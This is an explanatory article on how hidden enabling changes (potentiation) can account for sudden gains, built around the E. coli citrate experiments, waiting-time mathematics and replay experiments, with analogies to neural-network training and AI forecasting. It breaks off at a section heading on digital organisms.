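# Hidden enabling changes as an explanation of sudden capability gains in AI

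## The model: enabling changes that build up before a sudden gain

An enabling change is an earlier change in an evolving or learning system that makes a later ability possible or more likely without producing it. Evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain why a population of bacteria can live for thousands of generations without a useful trait and then acquire it. A similar pattern occurs in artificial intelligence. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, may score near zero on a task for most of its training and then master it quickly, and a new model may pass a test that its predecessor failed almost completely. A sudden gain is a large rise on a stated measure over a short stretch of time, training or model size.

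Whether enabling changes build up during a plateau matters for forecasting the next gain. If they do, a flat score is a poor guide to how close the gain is, and forecasters might do better by tracking some other quantity. Otherwise, there is nothing else to track.

### Two explanations for a long plateau

In the best-known biological case, bacteria began to feed on citrate after some 31,000 generations in its presence. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describe two possible explanations. A single, extremely rare mutation may have produced the trait, and could have done so at any time in any of the populations under study. Or the trait may have needed several mutations, the last of which could work only after the population had accumulated the earlier ones.

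On the rare-event explanation, a population at the end of the plateau is no closer to the gain than its ancestors were. On the history explanation, the population has been getting closer, though measuring the trait would not show it. Blount and colleagues point out that natural selection for the trait cannot spread the earlier mutations, because they do not yet confer it. Those mutations have to spread by luck or for some other reason, such as a different benefit. Biologists call the outcome contingent, in both common senses of the word, because it depends on earlier events that were partly accidental.

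Both explanations can be true at once. In a doctoral dissertation on the citrate case, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) concluded that earlier mutations had raised the rate of the final mutation enough to make it reachable, but the rate was still very low, so the population still had to wait for a rare event.

### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

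The standard vocabulary comes from *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012), which divides the evolution of a new trait into three processes. In potentiation, enabling changes make the trait more likely to appear by creating a background from which one further change can produce it. Actualization is that further change. In refinement, later changes make the trait effective.

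New traits usually start out weak, spread if they give even a slight advantage, and then improve as selection acts on further mutations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*). Refinement therefore needs its own name. A measure that registers only an effective ability will date the gain to the refinement phase, after the actualizing change.

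*Probing the Deep Genetic Basis of a Novel Trait in Escherichia coli* (Jagdish, Morris and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways potentiation can work. An earlier change may raise the rate at which the actualizing change occurs, for example by rearranging the genome so that a later rearrangement becomes physically easier. Or it may leave that rate unchanged but allow the actualizing change to have an effect when it occurs. The paper illustrates the second way with an organism that lives on substance A where substance B is also present. A mutation gives the organism an enzyme that turns B into A. The mutation is useless unless the organism can already carry B into the cell, so the gene for the transporter is an enabling condition, whatever its earlier function.

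Some changes, called anti-potentiating, also make a later ability less likely or make it harmful to acquire. Jagdish and colleagues cite mutations that helped the bacteria grow on glucose, their ordinary food, but set back the evolution of growth on citrate until other mutations compensated. Because a population's potential for an ability can fall as well as rise, the number of changes it has accumulated doesn't measure how close it is to gaining that ability.

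### How a replay experiment tells the explanations apart

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again. Biologists can now do this on a small scale with organisms that survive freezing, though Gould thought nobody could. In a replay experiment, they restart evolution many times from saved earlier states and count how often the ability appears again.

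*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) is a guide to replay experiments for people who evolve computer programs instead of bacteria. The experimenter begins with a run in which the ability appeared, preferably an ability that few runs gain. If 50 out of 50 runs gain it, the starting state already had all the potential it needed, so replays can't reveal a later increase. The experimenter then takes saved states from several points in the run and starts a batch of new runs from each, with the same settings as the original but new random events. The potentiation of a saved state is the share of its batch that gains the ability.

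If the ability depended only on a rare event that was equally likely at any time, replays from late states should succeed no more often than replays from early ones. If history mattered, replays from late states should succeed more often, and the share of successful replays should climb at the points where enabling changes occurred. Laboratory replays usually all run for the same number of generations, so a rare event alone would produce the same share from every starting point. For computer experiments, Ferguson and Lalejini recommend that every replay finish at the same total age. In a run of 1,000 generations, for example, a replay from generation 300 gets 700 more and a replay from generation 450 gets 550. A rare event alone would then produce a falling share, because later replays have less time for it to occur. A rising share is evidence against the rare-event explanation under either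 design, and stronger evidence under the second.

The share is an estimate, and larger batches make it more precise. With 100 replays, a measured potentiation of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and a batch with no successes is still compatible with a true chance of up to about 3%. Testing every saved state at that precision takes a lot of computation, so Ferguson and Lalejini advise starting with widely spaced states and then adding batches wherever the share has changed a lot, as in a binary search.

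A jump in the share shows when the enabling change arose, but not which change it was. If two mutations arose in the same interval, either one could be responsible, or both together. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities with an engineered replay. They build a starting state that never existed, with only one of the two mutations, and run a batch of replays from it.

### The same experiment on a neural network

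Applying the experiment to AI requires a few terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of an outcome is due to chance.

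A checkpoint serves as the frozen sample, and a new seed supplies new random events. To replay a network's history, a researcher loads a checkpoint, continues the training several times with a different seed each time, and counts how many of the continuations gain the ability. Unlike with bacteria, the researcher can also rerun the original history exactly if the program is fully reproducible, using the same seed and saving whatever the first run didn't record. A checkpoint that holds only the weights may be incomplete, because many training methods also carry forward running averages of earlier steps.

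### The mathematics of waiting

The same math describes the difference between one step and several, whether the steps are mutations or changes inside a network. Suppose first that a single event produces the ability and occurs at a constant rate r. If r is 1/30 per year, the average wait is 30 years. If the event has not happened yet, the chance that it happens in the next year is the same in year 50 as in year 1.

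Now suppose that the ability needs k steps in a fixed order, each occurring at rate r once the step before it is complete, and that only the last one shows on the measure. The total wait is a sum of k separate waits. *Waiting time models of cancer progression* (2008) gives the consequence for the average, which grows in proportion to the number of steps: k/r. The spread of possible waiting times follows a gamma distribution, which Webster (2018), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, derives as a special case of a more general method. The probability density for completing the last step at time t is

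f(t) = rᵏ tᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ʳᵗ / (k − 1)!

While t is small compared with 1/r, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the density grows as t to the power k − 1. With one step, the density is flat at the start. With three steps it grows from zero as the square of time, and with seven it grows as the sixth power. The chance of success therefore stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, even though every step has the same constant rate throughout. At long times the approximation fails. The chance per year, given that the last step has not yet come, levels off at r, because by then the process has probably finished every step except the last.

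Before any step has been completed, the average wait for three successive steps averaging 10 years each is 30 years, the same as for a single step averaging 30 years.

| Situation today | Average remaining wait | Chance of the gain within 5 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, none complete | 30 years | 1.4% | 58% |
| Three steps, one complete | 20 years | 9% | 80% |
| Three steps, two complete | 10 years | 39% | 95% |
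| One step averaging 30 years | 30 years | 15% | 63% |

The 1.4% is the probability that a process with an average of half an event in five years produces at least three, which is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵ (1 + 0.5 + 0.125). The 39% is the probability of at least one, 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵. A forecaster who learns that two of the three steps are complete should therefore multiply the five-year probability by about 27. Someone who watches only the final ability can't tell the first three rows apart, because the ability is absent in all of them. Even the well-informed forecaster can't predict the date of the gain, and at 39% it will probably not happen within the five years.

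The table also gives the expected results of a replay experiment on such a process, with each replay lasting five years. The share of successful replays would jump each time the starting point moved past a completed step, from 1.4% to 9% to 39%. For a one-step process, the share would be 15% from every starting point.

### What an uneventful stretch implies

Suppose 20 years pass without the ability appearing, and an observer knows the rates of the steps but cannot see which are complete. If the ability requires only one step, the chance of the gain within the next five years is still 15%. If it requires three, that chance has risen from 1.4% to about 20%, because at least one step has probably been completed. The probabilities that none, one or two are complete are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The overall five-year chance is an average over these cases. An observer who could see the steps would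 put it at 1.4%, 9% or 39%, depending on how many were complete.

Usually the rates are unknown too, so each failure is also evidence for lower rates. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this reasoning to forecast artificial general intelligence, which it defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It treats each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The effect is mild when the starting estimate is already low. On one of Davidson's settings, the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, and sixty years of failure lower it only to 1 in 360.

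Davidson also tried versions in which researchers had to reach several goals one after another. These lowered the probability of success in the early decades, as expected from the formula above. For the period up to 2036, the probability was about the same as in the simple version, because Davidson made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already reached by 2020. Adding hidden steps to a forecasting model therefore changes the forecast little unless there is also evidence about which steps are complete.

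Time in these models can be measured in calendar time, generations or training steps, and Davidson also ran the analysis with researcher-years and with computing power. The choice can matter a good deal when investment is growing, because a process with a steady rate per unit of computing will appear to accelerate over calendar time.

### Why the curve alone cannot reveal the steps

Cancer researchers tried the reverse inference seventy years ago, estimating the number of hidden steps from the steepness of a curve. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) took up a proposal that a cancer cell is the end result of seven successive mutations, which implies that the rate of new cases rises as the sixth power of age. Armitage and Doll plotted deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 for people between 25 and 74. For cancers of the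 oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the fitted powers ran from about 5 to 6.5. Other cancers, including those of the lung and breast, did not follow the rule, which Armitage and Doll attributed to exposures or hormones that change over a lifetime. That explanation is plausible, but it also allows the theory to fit quite a range of curves.

Armitage and Doll acknowledged that fewer than seven stages would produce the same sixth-power law if the rate of at least one of them increased with age, and that mechanisms without stages could produce it too. Some other conditions, including coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer, show a similar rise with age, and Armitage and Doll found it hard to believe that the same mechanism caused them all. Webster notes that, at early times, six steps at constant rates produce the same curve as three steps whose rates grow in proportion to time, or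 two steps whose rates grow as the square of time.

The chance of a gain also depends on whether the steps must happen in order. If the three ten-year steps of the worked example could happen side by side, in any order, the chance of completing all of them within five years would be 6% instead of 1.4%, but the curve would still start at zero and bend upwards in the same way. When several routes lead to the same outcome, their chances per unit of time add up, so the total may hide a mixture of short and long routes. Hidden steps would produce a steep rise after a plateau, but such a rise is weak evidence for them. Stronger evidence has to come from replaying the history or looking inside the system.

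Armitage and Doll also calculated how a temporary rise in the rate of one change would affect the number of cancers later in life. For the first change in the chain, a rise in early life has a large effect on the number of cancers at age 60. The same rise in middle age has very little effect, because too little time remains for the other changes to follow. For the last change, only the current rate matters. So if we look for the cause of an abrupt gain only in the period just before it, we will tend to find the actualizing change and miss the enabling ones.

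### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that hidden enabling changes explain a sudden gain combines three claims, and a case can support one without supporting the others.

The weakest claim is that enabling changes exist, meaning that something earlier in the history raised the chance of the gain. A rising share of successful replays is enough to establish this, even if nobody knows what changed.

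The claim that researchers can find the enabling changes afterwards is a stronger one. They have to identify particular mutations, or particular structures in a network, and show that adding or removing them alters the chance of the gain. Listing changes that came before the gain is not enough, because every successful run has many earlier changes and most of them had nothing to do with the outcome.

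Forecasting requires the strongest claim, that someone could have recognised the enabling changes while the outcome was still open. This takes an observable sign that appears before the gain and is absent or less common in runs where the gain never comes. Blount and colleagues had no such sign for their bacteria. The potentiating mutations gave the cells no known trait that a laboratory could screen for, so only replays could distinguish the cells that had potential from those that did not. Replays don't help a forecaster, because they start from a run whose outcome is already known.

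A change is hidden only from a particular measure, so a claim that a change was hidden is incomplete unless it names that measure. In one population of evolving programs, Ferguson and Lalejini found that the share of successful replays rose from 1% to 40% in a single generation. The best program in the population still passed exactly 75% of its test cases, so the test score did not show the change. Neural networks offer more measures, such as the score on a task, the training loss, and quantities that researchers read from inside the network, and a change may be obvious in one of these but missing from another. The choice of measure can also create the appearance of a jump. Some researchers hold that certain sudden gains in language models are steady improvements that look sudden because the score is all-or-nothing.

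## Bacteria that gained the ability to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment by dividing one strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* among twelve flasks. The experiment has since passed 60,000 generations. Each day the laboratory moves one hundredth of every culture into fresh broth, where the cells multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations and use up their food. Because the twelve populations share an ancestor and live in the same conditions, any differences between them must come from chance mutations and from natural selection acting on those mutations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Experimenters can later revive the frozen cells to compete against their descendants or to restart evolution from an earlier date.

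The broth contains very little glucose, which is the bacteria's food, and about twelve times that concentration of citrate. *E. coli* cannot live on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to tell it apart from similar species. It cannot get the citrate into the cell because it switches on the gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, only when oxygen is absent. Blount traced the citrate in the broth to a 1950 recipe for a procedure in which citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. Later laboratories kept using the recipe for other purposes and never changed the amount of citrate.

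One of the twelve populations began to use the citrate after about 31,000 generations. A simple mutation should not take that long. Barrick estimates in *Limits to predicting evolution* that each flask holds about half a billion cells at the end of a day and produces around 500,000 new mutations during that day. At that rate, a population produces as many mutations in about a month as there are possible single-letter changes in the genome. Most new mutations disappear at the next transfer, but over several years a population would have produced nearly all the simple ones many times.

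The researchers at first mistook the gain for contamination. On 25 January 2003, researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others, which meant that it held many more cells. Every earlier cloudy flask had contained foreign bacteria, so the researchers threw the culture away and restarted the population from its most recent frozen sample. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too. This time the researchers spread the cells on plates where citrate was the only food, and the cells grew. They also carried mutations found only in that population, which ruled out contamination.

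National Geographic's *A new step in evolution* (2008) dates the clouding to generation 33,127. When the researchers checked frozen samples, however, they found cells from generation 31,500 that could already use citrate, but too weakly to visibly change the flask. The cloudiness therefore marked the refinement of the ability, at least 1,600 generations, or about eight months of daily transfers, after the actualizing change.

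### Replaying the population's history

Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the population's history had mattered in replay experiments published in 2008. They revived 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, from many points in the population's past and looked for new citrate users among their descendants. They found 17 such mutants, which came from 13 clones, all dating from generation 20,000 or later.

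Blount tested 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and another 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. The ancestor's true rate could still be as high as about 3.6 mutants per 10 trillion cells.

In their 2012 genome study, Blount and colleagues placed the successful clones in the population's family tree. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches, or clades, which continued to coexist in the same flask, and the citrate users arose in the third.

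| Branch of the family tree | Clones replayed | Clones that produced citrate users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade 1 | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Clade 2 | 97 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Clade 3, where the ability first arose | 37 | 8 | 21.6% |

If the three branches had been equally likely to succeed, the probability of a result this uneven would have been about 0.0003. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two enabling mutations had occurred, one before the branches separated and another within clade 3.

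The evidence for the mutation in clade 3 is strong. The evidence for the earlier mutation is weaker because it depends on early clones having produced no citrate-eating mutants. If each early clone had the same chance of producing one as clones from the first two clades, a little under 3%, all 60 would still fail about one time in five. The ancestor also produced none, in nearly as many cells as those 60 clones combined. This strengthens the case for the earlier mutation, but it is still weaker than the case for the one in clade 3.

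### The mutation that switched on the transporter

The genome study also identified the actualizing change. A cell starts reading a gene at a stretch of DNA called a promoter, and the promoter of *citT* doesn't work when oxygen is present. In all nine citrate users that Blount and colleagues sequenced, a segment of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT* occurs at least twice in a row. The duplication placed the second copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. That promoter does work in oxygen, so the cell began to make the transporter.

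Several tests confirmed that this was the cause. The researchers checked clones from generations 33,000 to 40,000 and found the duplication in all 33 citrate users and in none of the 27 non-users. Thirteen descendants of one citrate user had lost the ability to use citrate, and all thirteen had also lost the duplication. When the researchers put the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from clade 3, the clone became able to use citrate, but very poorly. After its glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate. In the experiment, the next transfer would have come long before then. Even so, the altered clone had a measurable advantage of 1.0% over the unaltered one.

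A further mutation, which refined the ability, made it effective. The CitT transporter brings in a molecule of citrate only by sending out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, so the cell loses part of what it gains. The further mutation switched on another transporter gene, *dctA*, which lets the cell take the succinate back and exchange it for more citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) notes that strains rebuilt with only the *citT* and *dctA* changes can use all the citrate in the broth.

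Two mutations are therefore enough to produce the full ability, even in bacteria with almost none of the population's evolutionary history. The enabling changes must have done something other than supply components that the ability requires.

Blount and colleagues found evidence that these changes had altered the effect of the duplication rather than how likely it was to occur. They gave the ancestor and one clone from each clade a small ring of DNA that carries *citT* with its new promoter and is present in many copies per cell. All four strains could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from clade 3 grew fast. The others grew slowly and erratically. The researchers also examined 19 citrate users from the replays. If the enabling changes had made one particular rearrangement easier, most of these mutants should have had it. Instead, they had switched on *citT* in many ways, including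 duplications with different boundaries, a large inversion and pieces of mobile DNA inserted beside the gene. The study could not rule out that an enabling change had made the genome more prone to rearrangement in general.

### An enabling mutation that spread for another reason

Quandt and colleagues later identified one of the enabling mutations. It lies in *gltA*, the gene for citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate as part of the cell's central metabolism. The cell normally slows this enzyme when a product of the same metabolic cycle builds up, but the mutation removed most of that control.

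The mutation seems to have spread because it helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* releases while growing on glucose and eats once the glucose is gone. Quandt and colleagues took two clones from generation 25,000 and restored the ancestral version of *gltA* in each. In the ordinary broth, the mutation increased one clone's fitness by about 3.5% and had no measurable effect on the other's. When the researchers added acetate, the mutation helped both. The same mutation was harmful on acetate in the ancestor, so its benefit depended on earlier mutations.

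Quandt and colleagues then tested how the *gltA* mutation changed the effect of the *citT* duplication. They used the earliest known citrate user, from generation 31,500, and a version of it that had lost the duplication. They then made a second version of each strain with the ancestral *gltA*. The duplication was neutral or slightly helpful in cells with the *gltA* mutation, but very harmful in cells with the ancestral gene, because they took much longer to start growing after each transfer. In the long-term experiment, such cells would almost certainly have died out before a *dctA* mutation could make their new ability useful.

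This is good evidence that the earlier change mattered, because the researchers removed it and observed the effect. It would also have been hard to notice at the time. Sequencing of whole population samples detected the *gltA* mutation at generation 25,000, but by generation 30,000 it had fallen below the detection limit, which was between 1% and 5% of the population. It reappeared at generation 33,000 and was in nearly every cell 500 generations later. An observer tracking the most common types of cell would have seen the lineage with the greatest potential nearly disappear shortly before the gain.

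Once the bacteria could use citrate well, the *gltA* mutation became a handicap. A computer model of the cell's metabolism suggests this is because growth on acetate requires about 30% more citrate synthase activity than growth on glucose, while growth on citrate alone is best with none. At least eight different second mutations in or near *gltA* each reached at least 5% of the population, and by generation 38,000 one of them had taken over. The second mutations that researchers studied in detail made the enzyme less active than in the ancestor. A biologist who examined only the final bacteria would find this less active enzyme and might never guess that a more active one had once been important.

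### Moving the last mutation back in time

If potential had simply built up over the generations, the *citT* mutation should have helped early cells little and later ones more. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* by putting the mutation into bacteria from throughout the first 31,500 generations.

The natural duplication is unstable, so the researchers built a single copy of *citT* with its new promoter and inserted it elsewhere in the chromosome. As a control, they gave otherwise identical cells the same insert without *citT*. They grew the two versions together in the original broth and measured which did better. In the last strain before the gain, the insert with *citT* gave an advantage of 2.4%, close to the 2.2% they measured for the natural duplication, so it seems to be a fair substitute.

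Leon and colleagues grouped strains that were neighbours on the family tree and responded similarly to the mutation. The results for the line that led to the citrate users were as follows.

| Period | Effect of the *citT* mutation on competitive fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
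| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The *citT* mutation was probably slightly useful at the start, then clearly harmful, then neutral, and finally useful again. The population's potential to gain the ability therefore fell before it rose, and Leon and colleagues call the lineage anti-potentiated in the middle period. The mutation was often harmful in the wider population too. It made 11 of the 23 evolved clones they tested do worse, not counting the ancestor and the last strain before the gain, and five of those 11 lost more than 20% of their competitive fitness. Two of the worst affected grew to a higher final density with the mutation when they were alone, but they started growing so late that they lost badly to cells without it.

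Leon and colleagues suspect that mutations in central metabolism closed the path to citrate use. A mutation in the gene *nadR* occurred on the same stretch of the family tree as the first drop in the potential to evolve it, and all twelve populations acquired mutations in that gene. Mutations in *gltA* and another metabolic gene, *arcB*, occurred where the harm disappeared. These are still candidates, because other mutations arose on the same stretches. Only the *gltA* mutation has been tested directly by removing it.

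The insertion tests also affect how to interpret that removal test. The *gltA* mutation was necessary in a cell that had already adapted to glucose and acetate for thousands of generations. The ancestor had no such mutation and seems to have tolerated the *citT* change. So at least part of the *gltA* mutation's effect was to repair damage that earlier adaptations had caused. An enabling change may therefore do no more than restore a possibility the system started with.

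The first and last rows of the table are also hard to tell apart statistically, since Leon and colleagues found no strain that benefited significantly more from the mutation than the ancestor did. This is compatible with the replays, in which the ancestor never produced a citrate user, because the two experiments measure different things. In an insertion test, researchers add the mutation and measure whether it helps in competition. In a replay, the mutation has to arise on its own, and the cells then have to grow enough on citrate to reveal it. The ancestor grew poorly on citrate even with many copies of *citT*, so it could easily fail to produce a detectable citrate user in a replay while showing a small benefit in an insertion test.

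### Competition from better mutations

Leon and colleagues argue that competition kept the *citT* mutation from spreading early, even if it was slightly useful from the first day. The bacteria in these flasks do not exchange genes, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine in one descendant. Their lineages compete, and the weaker mutation usually disappears even if it improves on the ancestor.

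A type that grows 2.4% faster than its rivals doubles in number relative to them about every 42 generations. If it starts as one cell among the five million that enter a fresh flask, it needs roughly 900 generations to make up half the population. A type with a 5% advantage needs only about 450, so it can take over the flask and drive the first type to extinction while the first is still rare.

At the start of the experiment, the bacteria were poorly adapted to living on small amounts of glucose, and many mutations offered large improvements. Some of these mutations only had to break a gene. Many different changes can do that, so such mutations occurred far more often than the particular rearrangements that switch on *citT*. Leon and colleagues compared the measured benefit of the *citT* mutation with two models of the mutations that were succeeding at each stage. Even at generation 5,000,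 the benefit was average at best. By generation 29,000, the easy improvements for glucose had run out, and an advantage of 2.4% was among the best still available. A weak citrate user could then survive long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation.

Part of the enabling change was therefore that the successful lineage's competitors had slowed down, which even a complete list of that lineage's mutations would leave out. The researchers also tested whether the other bacteria in the flask had helped in a more specific way, for instance by releasing useful waste. They mixed a small number of citrate users and their unaltered twins into the population of generation 31,000. The citrate users' advantage over their twins was 0.9%, if anything lower than when the two types grew on their own, so there was no sign of such help.

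### Citrate users within weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich of the University of Idaho dispute that enabling mutations had much to do with the long wait. They started from a 1982 experiment in which the geneticist Barry Hall kept *E. coli* for two weeks in a broth whose intended food it could not digest, and accidentally obtained bacteria that lived on the citrate in the broth. If two weeks could be enough, the conditions in Lenski's flasks might explain why it took fifteen years there.

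The Idaho group used direct selection, in which the desired mutants can grow but their parents cannot. In some flasks citrate was the only food. Others also had a little glucose or glycerol, enough for about six generations, but the researchers waited a week between transfers instead of a day, so the cells spent most of each week with only citrate to eat. The group obtained 46 independent citrate users from several strains, most of them within 12 to 100 generations. The four they sequenced had extra copies of both *citT* and *dctA*, and some had captured a new promoter for *citT*, much as in the long-term experiment. Bacteria never gained the ability if the researchers had deleted *citT*.

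Counting in generations exaggerates the difference, because starving cells hardly divide. The successful cultures took between 19 and 134 days, which is still far less than fifteen years.

Most of the successes came from K-12, a different laboratory strain. But the group also tried the ancestor of Lenski's populations, using weekly transfers and the same citrate concentration as Lenski. Six of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks, compared with 15 of 16 for K-12. The mutants from Lenski's ancestor grew only weakly, and the researchers did not continue until they had a refined version, as they did with K-12.

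*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) gives two reasons for the delay in Lenski's flasks. The first is that selection was weak and intermittent. Extra copies of *citT* arise often but are easily lost. They help for only part of each day, after the glucose has run out, and may be a burden the rest of the time. When transfers are a week apart, cells with extra copies have time to multiply, so one of them is more likely to capture a promoter. The geneticists John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin proposed a similar explanation in 2016.

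The second reason is a defect in Lenski's strain. When K-12 detects succinate outside the cell, it switches on *dctA*. Lenski's bacteria descend from a different strain, *E. coli* B, in which a small deletion has disabled the sensor. They therefore need an additional mutation in *dctA* to recover the succinate they export. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have turned cloudy quickly.

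They put the chance of switching on *citT* at about 1 in 100,000 per cell, and that of the *dctA* mutation at about 1 in a billion. The combined chance is 1 in 100 trillion, and they think roughly 100 trillion cells had lived by the time of the gain. On this account, the population had to wait for a rare combination. At Barrick's rate of half a billion cells per flask per day, the twelve populations together would have produced about 30 trillion cells by generation 33,000. The expected number of successes would then be about 0.3, so one success in the whole experiment would not be surprising.

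Multiplying the two chances is questionable, however, because the mutations did not have to occur together. Cells with the *citT* duplication appeared first and multiplied for at least several hundred generations before the second mutation arose. Whether they could persist that long depended on whether the duplication helped or harmed them, which Leon and colleagues found varied with the cell's history. The estimate also gives every clone descended from Lenski's ancestral strain the same chance, so it cannot explain why clones from clade 3 succeeded about eight times as often as those from the other two clades.

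### What each side's experiments can establish

Leon and colleagues reply that direct selection hides the effect they were studying. When citrate is the only food, a cell that can use it even slightly beats a cell that can't, whatever other mutations it carries. A long delay before growth doesn't matter if the cell's competitors do not grow at all. Better use of glucose brings no advantage, so mutations that improve it no longer compete with those for using citrate. They would expect citrate users to appear quickly under these conditions from almost any starting point, so the quick results do not show that starting points were equally good under daily transfers.

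Minnich and Hovde argue that no special history was needed, because weak and strong selection both produced bacteria that express both transporters in oxygen. They also used a virus to carry the citrate mutation from one of their strains into ordinary K-12, which then grew well on citrate without any previous adaptation to it. This shows that the ability does not depend on a long list of accumulated mutations in K-12, which is a narrower claim than theirs. One population can still reach the same genes much more easily than another, and a mutation that gives a cell an ability in isolation may still disappear in competition.

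Some of the disagreement comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that biologists use it both for an event that is very unlikely and for an event that depends on an earlier one and may be quite likely after it. The Idaho experiments are strong evidence against the idea that *E. coli* is intrinsically very unlikely to evolve citrate use. The replays and insertion tests show that citrate use depended on earlier events, but only in one strain under one daily routine.

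Nobody in the dispute has reported running K-12 for years under Lenski's daily transfers, which would be the most direct test. If all the flasks became cloudy early, the defect in *E. coli* B would explain much of the wait, but not the differences between clones of *E. coli* B.

The evidence suggests that the wait had several causes. Citrate use gave only a small advantage in the broth, the strain needed an extra mutation to benefit fully, and for a long period the lineage's own adaptations and its competitors blocked the first step. The critics are right that different conditions could have revealed the possibility within weeks. Starving a sample of the bacteria would have shown more about what they could evolve to do than watching the flasks did. Similarly, a little further training can reveal an ability that a language model does not yet show.

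### Forecasting an innovation

Barrick, who took part in the genome study and the later insertion tests, says researchers can forecast some features of the experiment but not others. Competitive fitness has followed a regular curve in most of the populations. Researchers fitted a formula to the first 5,000 generations, and it predicted fitness over the next 45,000 quite accurately. An earlier formula had failed because it assumed a ceiling on fitness, which the bacteria passed. The successful formula lets fitness keep rising at a declining rate and uses no information about particular genes.

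Such forecasts fail when the conditions of competition change, as they did once that population could eat citrate. It then had a new food to adapt to, a much higher mutation rate, and new types of bacteria living on the citrate users' waste. Barrick notes that people most want to foresee these departures from the trend, since in medicine they include new pathogens and drug resistance. A forecaster's good record of predicting gradual improvement is no evidence that they can predict such departures.

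Barrick proposes early warning as a more realistic goal, like tsunami alarms. Seismologists cannot say when an earthquake will happen, but they can detect one and warn distant coasts before the wave arrives. Biologists could similarly sequence a population deeply enough to find dangerous mutants while they are still very rare. He also suggests using repeated experiments to map which dangerous changes are likely, as geologists map the regions where earthquakes occur.

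In the citrate case, such an alarm might have given up to about eight months' warning, since weak citrate users existed for that long before the flask became cloudy. Researchers also had a reason to look at the right gene, because a 1998 study had shown that K-12 could grow on citrate in oxygen when forced to make large amounts of CitT. But for most of those eight months the whole lineage made up less than about 1% to 5% of the population, too little to show up in the sequencing that Quandt and colleagues later used. The alarm would have needed a more sensitive method aimed at *citT*. It would also have detected the actualizing change but not the enabling changes before it.

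In *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, an interview Nautilus published in May 2026, the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin answers "No" when asked whether potentiation can be identified before the novelty it makes possible. His example is a kind of genetic switch that can control a gene from far away on the DNA strand. Erwin says that all animals have had these switches for some 600 million years, but that sponges, jellyfish and corals don't use them. More complex animals rely on them to use the same gene in many parts of the body. An observer could not have predicted this later use from the switches as they first appeared.

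Erwin also distinguishes novelty, the appearance of something new, from innovation, its success. Grasses appeared about 55 million years ago but remained unimportant for a long time before they spread across the continents. The citrate users went through the same two stages in a few months. Anyone who waits for success will notice the change late, but it may be possible to detect the novelty before it succeeds.

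Erwin's answer is hard to dispute for an ability that nobody has yet imagined. The insertion test suggests an exception for an ability whose final step researchers already know, because they can supply that step artificially and measure whether the present system would benefit. The test could show which of Lenski's other eleven populations would now gain from the *citT* mutation, before any of them acquires it. In 2018 Leon and colleagues could make only a conditional forecast for those populations. Competition from better mutations had faded in all of them, which should help, but they all carried *nadR* mutations and might still be anti-potentiated. None of the eleven had begun to use citrate by 2025, according to Minnich and Hovde.

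## Digital organisms that evolved logic and learning

Evolving computer programs are much easier to study than bacteria. A researcher can save every ancestor, undo any mutation and run thousands of replays.

Many of these experiments use Avida, a software platform in which short programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each organism has a genome, a list of instructions that it runs in order on a simulated processor. Copying errors sometimes change, add or remove an instruction in the offspring. The population lives on a grid, usually with room for 3,600 organisms, and each new organism overwrites another one nearby, so programs that copy themselves faster take over. They can become faster by copying more efficiently or by carrying out calculations that the experimenter rewards with extra running time.

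### Building a hard function from easier ones

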